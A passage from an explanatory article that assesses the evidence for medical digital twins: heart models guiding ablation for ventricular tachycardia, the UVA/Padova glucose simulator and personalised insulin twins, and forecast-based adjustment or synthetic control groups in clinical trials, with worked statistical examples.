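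The better figures for close emulations cover only cases where the records captured the comparison treatment and the outcome reasonably well, and where the trial had none of several features that are hard to copy. One of these features was starting treatment in hospital, which insurance claims often don't show. Hospital records do show it, but we can still learn little about intensive care from the 87 percent.

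Selection affects other figures too. The RCT-DUPLICATE project emulated 32 trials using American insurance claims, and its results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of the trials. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* explains that the project chose trials whose treatments, outcomes and entry criteria could be measured in claims data. Much of the relevant information is harder to find in cancer, and the review *Target trial emulation in oncology* reports that researchers could reproduce only 40 percent of the trials' entry criteria. Nine of 21 emulations met both of the review's tests, which correspond to the second and third rows of the table.

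All the emulations that Wang, Tang and colleagues reviewed came after the trial had published its results. Researchers who know a trial's result can adjust their analysis until it matches, or leave a failed emulation unpublished, and only 17 of the 49 studies had registered a protocol. The review also cites earlier work showing that studies of routine health data published before the corresponding trials markedly overestimated the benefits of treatment. Those studies weren't formal emulations, so their design may explain part of the overestimation, but emulations published before the trial reports would be much stronger evidence.

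Wang, Tang and colleagues describe a sensible approach in which researchers first emulate an existing trial and, if their results match the trial's, apply the same design to people the trial left out, such as pregnant women or the very old. A match supports the design, but doctors may prescribe to those people for different reasons, and the records may not include those reasons.

### Building in what is already known

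Modellers can also build known physiology into a model instead of learning everything from records. Vasopressors constrict blood vessels, so a modeller can write equations in which the drug raises blood pressure, whatever pattern appears in the records. Cornish and colleagues also note that confounding disappears if the recorded state and the action fully determine what happens next. They think this may be a reasonable assumption in some low-level physics and engineering, but rarely for something as unpredictable as a patient.

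The equations still need numbers, such as how much a given dose raises this patient's blood pressure. If modellers estimate that from routine records, they will probably underestimate the drug's effect, because the sickest patients get the highest doses and respond least. They could use a randomised trial or a laboratory experiment instead, but the number would then be an average or come from a different kind of patient. Pulse has known physiology built into it, but it still got sodium and chloride wrong in patients with sepsis.

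## How well do digital twins of the heart and of blood glucose predict real patients?

Digital twins of the heart can locate much of the tissue that causes one dangerous rhythm, and the FDA accepts a blood glucose simulator in place of animal tests of artificial-pancreas software. Both are based on physics or physiology that researchers already understood well. There is less evidence that patients do better when a twin guides their treatment.

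### Building a heart twin

Ventricular tachycardia is a very fast rhythm in the heart's lower chambers that can stop them pumping properly. It often arises in the scar left by a heart attack. Dead tissue doesn't conduct electrical signals, but narrow channels of living cells can survive inside it and conduct them slowly. If a signal leaves a channel after the surrounding tissue has recovered from the last beat, it sets off another beat and re-enters the channel.

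Suppose such a loop is 12 centimetres long and the tissue needs 250 milliseconds to recover. In healthy muscle, a signal travelling at 60 centimetres per second gets round in 200 milliseconds, meets tissue that can't yet respond, and dies out. If 4 centimetres of the loop run through a damaged channel at 20 centimetres per second, the trip takes 333 milliseconds. That is long enough for the tissue to recover, so the signal keeps circling and the heart beats 180 times a minute.

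In an ablation, doctors thread a catheter into the heart and burn the channel. The American College of Cardiology's *Efficacy and Safety of Catheter Ablation vs. Antiarrhythmic Drugs For Ventricular Tachycardia* (2025) summarises a randomised trial in which ablation did better than drugs at preventing death or serious arrhythmia. Doctors often struggle to find the channel. Ideally, they provoke the arrhythmia and trace its path, but many patients' blood pressure falls too far to allow this.

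Waight, Prakosa and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Heart Digital Twins Detect Substrate Abnormalities in Scar-Dependent Ventricular Tachycardia*, built twins of 18 patients in London who were about to have an ablation. They started with MRI scans, using a contrast agent that shows up scar. From the brightness of the image, they sorted the heart muscle into healthy tissue, dense scar and a damaged border zone. They then divided it into a mesh of about four million points, roughly 0.4 millimetres apart. To simulate a heartbeat, a computer solves an equation of this kind for the voltage V at every point:

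∂V/∂t = ∇·(D∇V) − I/C

The first term on the right describes the signal spreading from neighbouring tissue, where D is how easily it spreads in each direction. The second is the current I through the cell membranes, divided by the membrane's capacity C to store charge. In the London twins, dense scar carried no signal, and cells in the border zone responded slowly and passed the signal on less easily.

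The shape of the heart and its scar came from the patient, but the cells' electrical behaviour came from a general model of human heart cells, with the same changes made to every patient's border zone. The paths a signal can take are therefore specific to the patient, but its speed is much less so. This kind of twin is also fitted to a single scan, so under the strict definition it is a personalised model rather than a digital twin.

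The researchers then tried to set off the arrhythmia in each twin by stimulating seven places with six regular beats and up to four early ones. When a signal began to circle, they simulated a burn across the channel. Because a signal can also circle a burn, they repeated the process until they could no longer set off an arrhythmia. They found 92 targets in the 18 twins, 30 of them only after earlier simulated burns. This method guarantees that every twin ends up free of the arrhythmia, so that result is no evidence about the real heart.

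### Checking the twins against 18 hearts

Doctors treated the 18 patients in the usual way, without seeing the twins' targets, and recorded signals from inside the heart. They found 26 zones where conduction slowed sharply, and 21 of them (81 percent) lay within 5 millimetres of a target.

That is better than chance, but by less than it sounds. The targets were strips about 8 millimetres wide that covered roughly 22 percent of the scar. A margin of 5 millimetres on each side more than doubles their width, so the targets and margins together might cover half the scar. If the 26 zones were scattered over the scar at random, about 13 would count as found, and 21 or more would count about once in 800 tries. This is a rough estimate, since some margins overlap and zones in the same heart aren't independent.

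Slow conduction is also only a clue to where the arrhythmia runs. In a second paper on the same patients, *Heart Digital Twins Predict Features of Invasive Reentrant Circuits and Ablation Lesions* (2025), Waight and colleagues compared the targets with the arrhythmias themselves. The doctors had set off 43 arrhythmias and found the critical part of the circuit in 16. In 13 of those 16, that part lay within 5 millimetres of a target. But only 22 percent of the regions the twins flagged contained a critical site that the doctors had confirmed.

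The twins may have found circuits that the doctors missed. The doctors stimulated fewer places, worked under general anaesthesia, and in most patients mapped only the inner surface of the heart, whereas the twins placed over 40 percent of the circuits on the outer surface. Alternatively, some of the predicted circuits may not exist. The doctors burned only 54 percent of the target area on average, yet afterwards they could no longer set off an arrhythmia in 16 of the 18 patients. The untreated targets could have been harmless, or they could cause arrhythmias later. The researchers could check whether arrhythmias returned more often in patients with more untreated target area.

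Errors in reading the scan may also produce false targets. In the 2026 paper *Accounting for uncertainty in computational models of ventricular tachycardia improves ablation guidance*, researchers ran several versions of each patient's model with different reconstructions of the scar and combined the results into a heat map. A doctor has more reason to burn a spot that appears in nine out of ten versions than one that appears in only one.

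### Ten patients and no control group

*Digital Twin-Guided Ablation for Ventricular Tachycardia* (2026), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Jonathan Chrispin, Natalia Trayanova and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, reported the first study to use digital twins of the heart to guide treatment. The study did not compare twin-guided ablation with standard care. In the American Heart Association's article *Digital heart twin offers potential new tool for treating dangerous heart rhythms* (2025), Michael Waight said the next step would be a trial making that comparison.

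The TWIN-VT study had the FDA's investigational permission for ten patients at one hospital, all of whom had previously had heart attacks. Doctors loaded the twins' targets into the catheter guidance system and aimed only at those. The letter reports that "no VT was inducible at the end of the procedure" in any patient. There were no complications around the time of the procedure.

Ten out of ten is less remarkable given that the London doctors succeeded in 16 out of 18 without seeing the twins. At that rate, ten successes in a row would happen by chance about 31 percent of the time. *Outcomes of ventricular tachycardia ablation facilitated by pre-procedural cardiac imaging-derived scar characterization* reports a lower success rate in a registry of 171 patients whose doctors used scans to help plan the procedure. After the first round of burns, doctors could no longer trigger an arrhythmia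 in 72 percent of patients. At that rate, ten successes in a row would happen only about 4 percent of the time.

A patient can also pass this test and still have the arrhythmia come back. According to the review *Three-Dimensional Perspective on Scar-Related Ventricular Tachycardia Substrate*, drugs, anaesthesia and where doctors stimulate the heart all affect whether they can set off an arrhythmia, and the test is insufficient on its own.

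Two of the ten patients each had one arrhythmia episode within a month, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Doctors Used 'Digital Twins' of Patients' Hearts to Fix Their Irregular Heartbeats*. Their implanted defibrillators corrected the episodes, and neither patient has had another. Average follow-up was about 13 months. By then, eight patients had stopped their antiarrhythmic drugs and the other two had reduced their doses. The title of Johns Hopkins University's press release, *Digital twin hearts deliver 100% success in arrhythmia trial*, implies that nobody had a recurrence, but epocrates' synopsis of the letter, in *Digital twin heart shows promising results in arrhythmia ablation* (2026), also reports two early ones.

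There were therefore no recurrences if we exclude the first month as a healing period, and two if we include it. This choice greatly affects the statistics. Waight and colleagues put recurrence after conventional ablation at 31 to 48 percent in recent large trials, and the Johns Hopkins team compares its result with a typical rate of 40 percent.

| | No recurrences in ten | Two recurrences in ten |
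|---|---|---|
| True recurrence rates compatible with the result (95% interval) | 0 to 31% | 2.5 to 56% |
| Chance of a result at least this good if the true rate were 40% | 0.6% | 17% |
| The same, if the true rate were 31% | 2.4% | 36% |

The 0.6 percent is the chance that all ten patients would avoid a recurrence if each had a 60 percent chance of doing so (0.6^10). Luck is a poor explanation for the result if early episodes don't count, but ten patients are too few to rule it out if they do. The university's comparison of 100 percent success with the usual 60 percent is fair only if the studies behind the 60 percent also left out early episodes.

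Even if none of the ten patients had a recurrence, the lack of a control group would be a bigger problem than luck. The 40 percent figure comes from other patients treated by other doctors. Suppose the Johns Hopkins doctors would have had a 15 percent recurrence rate treating these ten patients without twins. The chance of all ten staying well would then have been about 20 percent. A 15 percent rate is conceivable, because the doctors were specialists at a leading hospital and the method needs a clear scan, which only 18 of the 37 patients screened in London had.

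The time saved is more persuasive. According to Smithsonian magazine, the procedure usually takes about three hours and took about 30 minutes with the twins. Patient selection seems unlikely to explain a gap that large, and less time under anaesthesia would be worth having even if recurrences were no rarer. (Doctors save the time by not searching for targets, so the comparison leaves out the work of building the twin beforehand.)

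Babak Nazer, a cardiac electrophysiologist at the University of Washington who was not involved, said that larger studies would show whether the method is "a game-changer or a physiologically elegant widget". A useful trial need not be huge. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in recurrence from 40 to 20 percent, it would need about 79 patients in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.2² ≈ 79

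### Randomised trials of guided ablation

One randomised trial has tested a "digital twin" for ventricular tachycardia, though in a looser sense of the term. IHU Liryc (2026), the heart-rhythm institute in Bordeaux whose spin-off company makes the twin, describes a trial of 113 patients at 14 European centres. Half had a conventional ablation. For the other half, doctors planned the ablation using a three-dimensional model that showed where a CT scan had found scar. The average procedure took 120 minutes with the model and 149 without it.

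After a year, 77 percent of the patients in the guided group had had no recurrence, compared with 67 percent of the others. With so few patients, the 95 percent interval for that difference runs from about 6 points worse to 27 points better, so the difference could easily be due to chance. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Computed Tomography-Guided Catheter Ablation for Ventricular Tachycardia* shows that the researchers designed the trial mainly to measure how long the procedure took. The trial is good evidence that planning from a scan saves time. But the doctors took their targets from the scan itself, so the trial did not test whether simulated arrhythmias predict real ones.

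Trials in atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers, come closer to testing a simulation. The standard ablation isolates the veins that bring blood from the lungs. Baek, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Outcomes of Computational Virtual Mapping-Guided Catheter Ablation*, randomly assigned 170 patients to that treatment alone or with further burns at places chosen by simulation. The simulation-guided group had better heart rhythm afterwards. The European Society of Cardiology (2025) reported a similar benefit in a later trial, CUVIA-PRR, where simulation did not make the procedure less safe or longer.

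In both trials the guided group had extra ablation, so we can't tell whether the simulation chose the right places or whether extra ablation anywhere would have helped. A new trial could settle this by adding a third group that has the same amount of extra ablation at places doctors choose without the simulation. It would also help if an independent team ran it. The society's *Digital twin technology helps reduce the recurrence of atrial arrhythmias* (2025) lists Hui-Nam Pak, who worked on both trials, as inventor on the patent for the system.

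Researchers have also begun to simulate drugs. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* describes a study that built twins of the left atrium, one of the heart's upper chambers, for 115 patients and simulated rising doses of the drug amiodarone. The review treats such models' drug rankings as hypotheses until researchers have compared them with patients' actual outcomes.

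### A glucose simulator in place of animals

The best-known glucose model is the type 1 diabetes simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua, usually called UVA/Padova. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they have to inject it or use a pump. At its simplest, the model is a running account of the glucose in the body:

change in glucose = glucose from meals + glucose from the liver − uptake by tissues − loss in urine

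Insulin increases glucose uptake and reduces the liver's glucose output. Other equations describe how slowly a meal leaves the stomach and how long insulin takes to reach the blood from under the skin. These delays make automatic control difficult, because a controller that keeps adding insulin until glucose starts to fall will have given far too much.

*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2009) describes the simulator's 300 virtual people: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. They differ in characteristics such as how strongly insulin acts, with values based on data from real individuals and chosen to span the variation among people with the disease. The simulator also reproduces the errors of particular glucose sensors and the small steps in which particular pumps deliver insulin. A developer can therefore give all 300 the same dinner, let the control software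 respond to imperfect readings, and count how many have dangerously low glucose by morning.

In January 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of such software. In *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, Cobelli (2022) shows that simulation replaced animal trials on the path from concept to product, but human trials remained. The University of Virginia said the decision cut development time from several years to six months.

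The FDA was right to accept the simulator for this purpose, because it only had to screen out bad software before a supervised human trial. A wrong rejection would mean the developer lost a good algorithm, while doctors would be monitoring the first volunteers if a bad one passed. Animal testing was also a weak alternative, since a few diabetic animals can't represent the range of insulin needs from small children to grown men.

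The first multinational trial began that year. Developers had designed the control algorithm entirely on the simulator. Twenty adults in Virginia, Padua and Montpellier then used it during a hospital stay of about 22 hours and had fewer overnight episodes of low glucose than with their usual treatment.

This result supports the algorithm more than the simulator, because a controller that keeps taking readings can correct for errors in the model. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL in the simulator but by only 40 in the real patient. To bring glucose from 160 down to 110, the controller gives one unit. Glucose settles at 120, so the controller gives another fifth of a unit, which brings it to 112. The patient does well even though insulin's real effect was a fifth smaller than in the model.

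A direct check compares simulated glucose with real glucose after the same meals and doses. The simulator's developers made this comparison in 2014 with an updated version and found that the virtual adults, as a group, matched the participants in a clinical trial. Agreement between groups is enough to screen software but not to set one person's dose.

### Fitting a glucose twin to one person

To build a twin of one person, software has to estimate that person's parameters and keep correcting them. The review *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* mentions Kalman filtering as one method. The filter compares each prediction with the next sensor reading and moves part of the way towards it:

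new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

K, the weight given to the sensor reading, is the model's error variance divided by the sum of the model's and the sensor's error variances. If the model predicts 160, the sensor shows 140 and both are equally reliable, K is 0.5 and the new estimate is 150. The software can adjust the person's parameters in the same way.

Updating a twin can make it less accurate, although the review expects it to bring the twin ever closer to the real person. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a woman's glucose by 50 mg/dL. She takes a unit and then eats some biscuits without recording them, which raises her glucose by 30, so the overall fall is only 20. If the software treats her food diary as complete, it will estimate that a unit lowers her glucose by only 20. The next time she needs a fall of 50, it will recommend two and a half units, which would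 lower her glucose by 125. A sensible filter would change the estimate gradually, and a sensible pump would cap the dose, but frequent unrecorded snacks could still make both the estimate and the dose wrong.

A neural network trained on one person's readings could forecast glucose well on an ordinary day and still predict that extra insulin would raise glucose, because people take their largest doses with their largest meals. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* (2026) therefore tests neural-network twins by changing the insulin or carbohydrate and checking whether the predicted response is physiologically plausible.

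The same paper summarises the strongest evidence that individually fitted twins can improve care, a six-month randomised trial in people who already used automated insulin pumps. Every two weeks, the researchers used each participant's twin to optimise the pump's settings and replayed past days to show what other settings would have done. Participants spent more time with their glucose in the target range, and their glycated haemoglobin, which reflects average glucose over about three months, also improved.

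The replays are counterfactual, but patients can try the suggested settings over the following fortnight. However, the trial tested the whole programme, and people who review their glucose every two weeks may also start to eat or dose more carefully. A trial can separate these effects by giving both groups the same technology except for the part being tested. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses* describes a 12-week trial in Montreal in which everyone used an app, but only one group's app adjusted their insulin settings each week.

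This matters even more in type 2 diabetes, where diet and weight loss can greatly change glucose. In *One-year outcomes of a digital twin intervention for type 2 diabetes*, Shamanna, Erukulapati and colleagues (2024) reviewed the records of people who had used a commercial programme from Twin Health, which employs some of the researchers. People who join such a programme may be unusually ready to change how they eat, and this kind of study can't show how much of any improvement came from the twin.

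### Why these twins work, and what they leave out

Engineers could build these twins because researchers had worked out much of how heart cells fire and how insulin acts long before anyone fitted a model to a particular patient. The patient's data only had to fill in what differed from person to person. The questions were also narrow, such as where to burn heart tissue or how much insulin to give, and an instrument could measure the answer.

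Errors in a glucose twin also show up sooner. A sensor that takes a reading every five minutes provides 288 checks a day. A heart twin gets one set of checks during the procedure, and doctors may then wait a year to learn whether the arrhythmia has come back. Partly for this reason, a glucose twin can be corrected using its errors with the same patient, while developers of heart twins mostly use errors with one patient to improve the twins of later patients.

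Both kinds of twin leave out much about the patient. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that their heart twins ignore antiarrhythmic drugs and anaesthesia. The twins also represent the scar as it was on the day of the scan, so another heart attack could create a circuit that nobody simulated. A patient might also stop taking her tablets, or vomit enough to upset the salts her heart depends on, and the twin would not reflect either change.

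Behaviour matters more for glucose than for the heart because patients do things that change their blood glucose several times a day. They misjudge the carbohydrate in a restaurant meal, go for a run or drink alcohol, and an infection can sharply raise their need for insulin. The 20 adults in the first trial experienced very little of this during 22 hours in hospital. Developers can add forgotten doses and fevers to a simulator, but they would need data from everyday life to know how often these happen, separately and together.

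## Can forecasts replace the control group of a clinical trial?

Forecasts can make a control group smaller, but they can't yet replace one in a trial meant to prove that a drug works. Companies sell two designs as "digital twins". In the first, researchers still randomly assign every participant to the drug or the control group, and the forecasts only help them analyse the results. In the second, forecasts replace some or all of the control patients. A company could use the same model for both, but a forecasting error that does almost no harm in the first design can make a useless drug look effective in the second.

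### Adjusting the analysis

Patients in a trial would fare differently even if nobody treated them. Over a year, some people with Alzheimer's disease barely decline and others decline a lot, and this variation can hide the effect of a drug. Analysts can remove part of the variation if they know at the start who is likely to get worse.

Unlearn's method for doing this is prognostic covariate adjustment, or PROCOVA. It has three steps:

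1. Developers train a model on earlier patients who received a placebo or usual care. The model uses a person's baseline data to forecast their outcome without the new drug.
2. Statisticians compare the forecasts with the outcomes of other past patients, and use the result to work out how many people the new trial needs.
3. After the trial, they fit this equation to everyone's results:

outcome = a + b × treatment + c × forecast + error

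Treatment is 1 for participants who got the drug and 0 for the controls, so b is the estimated effect of the drug. The software estimates c, the weight given to the forecast, from the trial's own data.

If ρ is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, adjusting for the forecasts leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance in outcomes. The number of participants needed falls in proportion, so with ρ = 0.5, a trial that would need 1,000 people without adjustment needs about 750. With ρ = 0.3, it still needs about 910.

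### When the forecast is wrong

In a hypothetical trial of an ineffective drug, patients lose 4 points on a memory test over a year whether or not they take it. The model predicts that they will lose 5.

| | Forecast loss | Actual loss | Better than forecast by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug group | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Control group | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Both groups do 1 point better than forecast, so the estimated effect of the drug is zero, which is correct. Errors that differ from person to person also balance out on average, because patients were assigned to groups at random. If the forecasts were unrelated to the outcomes, c would be close to zero and the forecasts would have almost no effect on the estimate. *On the uncertainty from the first-stage estimation of prognostic covariate adjustment* (2026) gives the general result that, as a randomised trial gets larger, PROCOVA's estimate approaches the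 true average effect even if the forecasts and the equation are both wrong.

Poor forecasts reduce a trial's precision, which matters if the company relied on good forecasts to enrol fewer patients. Suppose it enrols 750 people because it expects a correlation of 0.5 between forecasts and outcomes. If the forecasts turn out to be useless, the trial's chance of detecting a real effect falls from the planned 80 percent to about 68 percent, and a good drug could fail as a result.

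Forecasts also save less if the analysts would have adjusted for a few baseline measurements anyway, such as the first score on the memory test, as trials commonly do. If those measurements alone had a correlation of 0.45 with the outcome, the trial would need about 800 people without forecasts. Adding forecasts that raised the correlation to 0.5 would then save about 50 people, not 250.

A complicated model helps most when the outcome depends on the baseline measurements in a complicated way. Unlearn tested this with simulated trials. Adding forecasts to ordinary adjustment did not improve the estimated treatment effect when the relationship was a straight line, but it reduced the estimate's average squared error by almost two thirds when the relationship was curved. The reduction was only 3 percent when the new participants differed from the patients the model was trained on.

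### The European opinion and the results so far

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published these simulations in its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022). The agency accepted PROCOVA for the main analysis of mid-stage and late-stage randomised trials. It was willing to accept the method whatever model produced the forecasts because it treated PROCOVA as a special case of a standard analysis.

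The opinion covers only continuous outcomes, such as a test score, and not whether a patient died. The company must finalize the model before the trial and should show that the model offers an advantage over ordinary adjustment. If the company wants to enrol fewer people, it must allow for the forecasts being less accurate than they were for past patients. Unlearn's rule of thumb is to multiply the correlation by a number close to 1 if developers have tested the model extensively on outside data, and by perhaps 0.5 if they built and tested it on the same data. In the second case, a correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.25, and the reduction in enrolment drops from 25 percent to about 6 percent. The trial must still be large enough to detect side effects.

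EMA did not approve any method for building the model, because it could not tell whether good forecasts would be possible for every disease. A company can therefore cite the opinion to support its analysis, but not as evidence that its forecasts are accurate.

Unlearn's main demonstration reanalyzed a finished trial in which 402 people with Alzheimer's had received either an omega-3 fatty acid or a placebo. In similar past patients, forecasts from two models had correlations of 0.36 and 0.43 with the outcome. After reducing these correlations by a tenth as a precaution, Unlearn calculated that the trial would have needed 361 participants with the first model or 343 with the second, which is 10 or 15 percent fewer. The estimates from these smaller trials were about as precise as the original trial's on the main outcome, but 6 percent less precise on a second one. EMA objected that the analysis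 left out people who had dropped out of the trial, and said it would not accept this omission in a real submission.

Other results are similar. *Enhancing Longitudinal Clinical Trial Efficiency with Digital Twins* (2024) estimates savings of 7 and 13 percent for another analysis of an Alzheimer's trial. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (Yang, 2026) cites a 9 to 15 percent reduction in unexplained variance in an Alzheimer's trial called AWARE. *A Weighted Prognostic Covariate Adjustment Method* (2023) describes a saving of 20 percent of the control group, which is a tenth of all participants if the two groups are the same size.

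A 15 percent saving corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39, so the forecasts in these Alzheimer's trials were less useful than the one in the 1,000-person example. The savings in the first two analyses are also relative to no adjustment, and would be smaller relative to the adjustments trial statisticians normally make. A 10 percent cut is still worth having in a trial that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, especially since a bad forecast can't make an ineffective treatment look effective.

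Few companies seem to have taken up the offer. When statisticians from European drug regulators met colleagues from industry in May 2026, the regulators had seen only a few submissions that combined many measurements into one score, according to the minutes from EFSPI (2026), a federation of drug-industry statisticians. The regulators disliked that nobody could interpret such scores, and some doubted that trials should be made smaller because of them at all. The industry side asked why a score needs to be interpretable if its only purpose is precision. Industry has the better argument here, because randomisation makes the estimate valid and a score nobody understands can't bias it. The regulators' concern about smaller trials is stronger, because a trial with 750 people is worse at finding a rare side effect than one with 1,000, however good the forecasts are.

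### Taking the control group away

If the company in the invented trial had no control group, it would have only the first row of the table. The model predicts that untreated patients will lose 5 points, and the treated patients actually lose 4, so the company would report a benefit of 1 point that doesn't exist.

Yang gives the size of this error as a formula:

bias = average forecast − average outcome the same people would have had without the drug

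The second term is the outcome patients would have had without the drug, and a trial in which everyone gets the drug contains no data on it. A company can show that its model was accurate for past patients, but as Yang points out, that doesn't guarantee it will be accurate for the people in the new trial.

Enrolling more patients makes the problem worse, because a larger trial measures the gap between forecast and outcome more precisely without removing the model's error from that gap. If the losses have a standard deviation of 10 points and there is no other source of error, a trial would find a statistically significant benefit from the useless drug about 17 percent of the time with 100 treated patients and about 52 percent of the time with 400. The usual standard allows such false positives 2.5 percent of the time.

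### How forecasts go out of date

The model might predict a loss of 5 points because patients lost that much before standard care improved. Unlearn told the EMA that it had started with Alzheimer's partly because standard care had hardly changed in 17 years. Regulators have since approved two drugs that slow the disease, lecanemab and donanemab, so forecasts based on older placebo groups may be too pessimistic for patients who now take either drug.

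Differences in measurement can have the same effect. One hospital may score a memory test more generously than another, or a trial may need a result at two months when the old studies tested people once a year. Patients also often report feeling better when they believe they are being treated. Records of untreated patients don't include this placebo response, so comparing a drug with those records counts the response as part of the drug's effect.

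Trial volunteers may also be fitter or better supported at home than the patients in the records. Analysts can adjust for measured differences, but unmeasured confounders remain, as in any treatment comparison based on records. Chao-Yi Wu, a neurology researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, pointed out in a webinar held by the MRCT Center (2026), a clinical trials policy centre, that people who drop out of trials tend to be sicker and less engaged. If a model has learned mostly from patients who stayed to the end, its forecasts will be too optimistic for those who drop out, which would make a good drug look worse than it is.

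### Testing forecasts as controls

Researchers can measure these errors by analysing the control group of a finished randomised trial as if it were a trial of its own, comparing its patients with forecasts or with outside patients. Nobody in the group received the drug, so the estimated effect should be zero.

Bertolini, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials*, did this with two trials, one in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) and one in Huntington's disease. They also compared the treated groups with outside controls and checked the result against the original trial. Bertolini, Fuller and their colleagues all work for Unlearn, which sells such forecasts.

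Their preferred method corrects the forecasts using earlier patients' actual outcomes:

expected outcome without the drug = average forecast for trial participants + weighted average of (actual − forecast) for earlier patients

The weights are larger for earlier patients who resemble the participants. If the model predicted a loss of 5 points for such patients and they lost 4.5, the method reduces the expected loss by half a point. Statisticians call the method "doubly robust" because it works if either the forecasts or the weights are right, provided the data include all the confounders. But it can't correct for a change in care. If the earlier patients did lose 5 points, the correction is zero, even if similar patients today would lose 4.

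| Average error, as a share of the outcome's standard deviation | ALS | Huntington's |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust method | 6% | 14% |
| Forecasts alone | 11% | 14% |
| Methods using only earlier patients' outcomes | 11% | 20–23% |

Some of this is chance, since even an unbiased method would rarely have an error of exactly zero, and most of the errors were too small to distinguish from zero. But small errors matter when drug effects are small. In Unlearn's Alzheimer's example, the trial was meant to detect an effect of about 34 percent of a standard deviation. An error of 14 percent of a standard deviation would be two fifths of that effect.

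A trial that accepts this risk can be much smaller. Bertolini and colleagues calculate that a trial without controls could, at best, need a quarter as many people as a randomised one. Removing the control group halves the number, and a perfect forecast halves it again because it has no random variation of its own. In practice, the saving depends on how closely the earlier patients resemble the new ones. In the ALS and Huntington's trials, each earlier patient was worth between 0.2 and 0.6 of a well-matched control. At 0.4, a company with records of 1,000 earlier patients would need to treat about 670 people to match a randomised trial of 1,000, if the forecasts explained none of the variation.

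Wu's team built two comparison groups for a finished trial of regular video calls with isolated older people, one from matched real patients and one from simulated patients. Comparisons with the two groups led to largely the same conclusions about which participants had benefited, with agreement of 0.92 on one test and 0.87 on another. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with the trial's own controls, because both groups came from past data and could share an error.

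### Keeping some real controls

A hybrid trial randomises some patients to a control group and supplements that group with forecasts or patients from outside the trial. *Revolutionizing Clinical Trials* (2025) proposes setting a minimum number of real controls and adding virtual ones, which could also let a trial compare several treatments at once.

When analysts combine real controls with forecasts, the bias from forecast error is proportional to the weight on the forecasts. If the real controls lose 4 points, the forecast loss is 5, and the analysts weight the two equally, a useless drug appears to save half a point. In a cautious design, analysts compare the real controls' outcomes with the forecasts for those same patients and reduce the weight on the forecasts if the two disagree.

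A small control group is unlikely to reveal a small error in the forecasts. With the standard deviation of 10 points used above, 100 real controls would reveal a 1-point error only about 17 percent of the time. Revealing it 80 percent of the time would take nearly 800, and a company with that many real controls has little reason to add forecasts as extra controls. If the analysts are so cautious that they give the forecasts no weight as controls, the trial is an ordinary randomised trial, in which they can still use the forecasts for adjustment.

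Unlearn noted in its application to EMA that methods which borrow past patients' outcomes can't strictly control the rate of false positives. The European regulators at the May 2026 meeting were still concerned about false positives from Bayesian methods, which statisticians often use for borrowing. They wanted companies to first explain why a trial needed outside data, and then choose a method.

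### Two current cases

Epicrispr, an American biotechnology company, uses forecasts as controls in testing a gene therapy for facioscapulohumeral muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease in which people gradually lose muscle. Its chief executive, Amber Salzman, explained the approach in Clinical Leader's *Digital Twins Enhance Disease Progression Measurements In FSHD* in July 2026. A model uses each patient's first MRI scan and clinical details to predict how much muscle they would lose without treatment, and the company compares this prediction with a later scan. In an interim analysis, patients had gained muscle, whereas the model had predicted a loss.

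A gain in muscle is more persuasive than a slower loss, because a forecasting error could explain it only if the model were wrong about the direction of the disease as well as its speed. But the forecasts can't rule out other explanations. Patients who have just received a promising treatment may exercise more, or the trial may process its scans differently from the studies that supplied the training data. More muscle also doesn't necessarily mean better movement. Salzman presents the scans as an early indicator and says they don't replace measures of how patients feel and function.

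The evidence is reasonable for deciding whether to continue developing the drug, which is the company's main decision at this stage. *Epicrispr lands $90M to advance epigenetic editing drug for rare muscle disease* (Alvarado, 2026) describes the trial as an early-stage study that has finished enrolling. A false positive would waste money and expose more volunteers to a useless therapy, but a later trial could still catch it. Using the same comparison to approve the drug would remove that safeguard.

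The German drug company Boehringer Ingelheim announced a project with Microsoft in October 2026 to develop digital patient twins, starting with lung health (Boehringer Ingelheim, 2026). According to Move the Needle, they will study whether twins can support synthetic or hybrid control groups. The project is therefore mainly about the second design, although the same forecasts could also be used for adjustment. It is still feasibility research and has no trial results. Lung patients will be a hard test because many also have other illnesses, and a model that is accurate on average may be inaccurate for them.

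### Fewer people on placebo

The ethical argument for using forecasts is that people with a serious illness join trials hoping to get the new drug, and a control group denies it to some of them. This argument is weaker if nobody yet knows whether the drug works. Controls usually still get standard care, and they are better off if the drug turns out to be harmful. If a trial that used forecasts wrongly found that the drug works, many more people would take a useless drug than would have received a placebo in the trial.

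Companies can also reduce the number of people on placebo without giving up randomisation. If the forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, the trial that needs 500 people in each group without adjustment could keep 500 on the drug and put only 300 on placebo, with no loss of precision. With the 15 percent saving from Unlearn's Alzheimer's example, it would need about 370 on placebo. The trial would be slightly larger than an adjusted trial with equal groups, but fewer people would go without the drug.

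Wu argued that the approval of lecanemab and donanemab makes it increasingly hard to justify giving Alzheimer's patients only a placebo. That is a good reason not to withhold those drugs, but researchers could still run a controlled trial by giving everyone an approved drug and randomly adding either the new drug or a placebo. Forecasts based on untreated patients would be a poor substitute for that placebo group, because comparing the new drug with them could show at most that it is better than no treatment.

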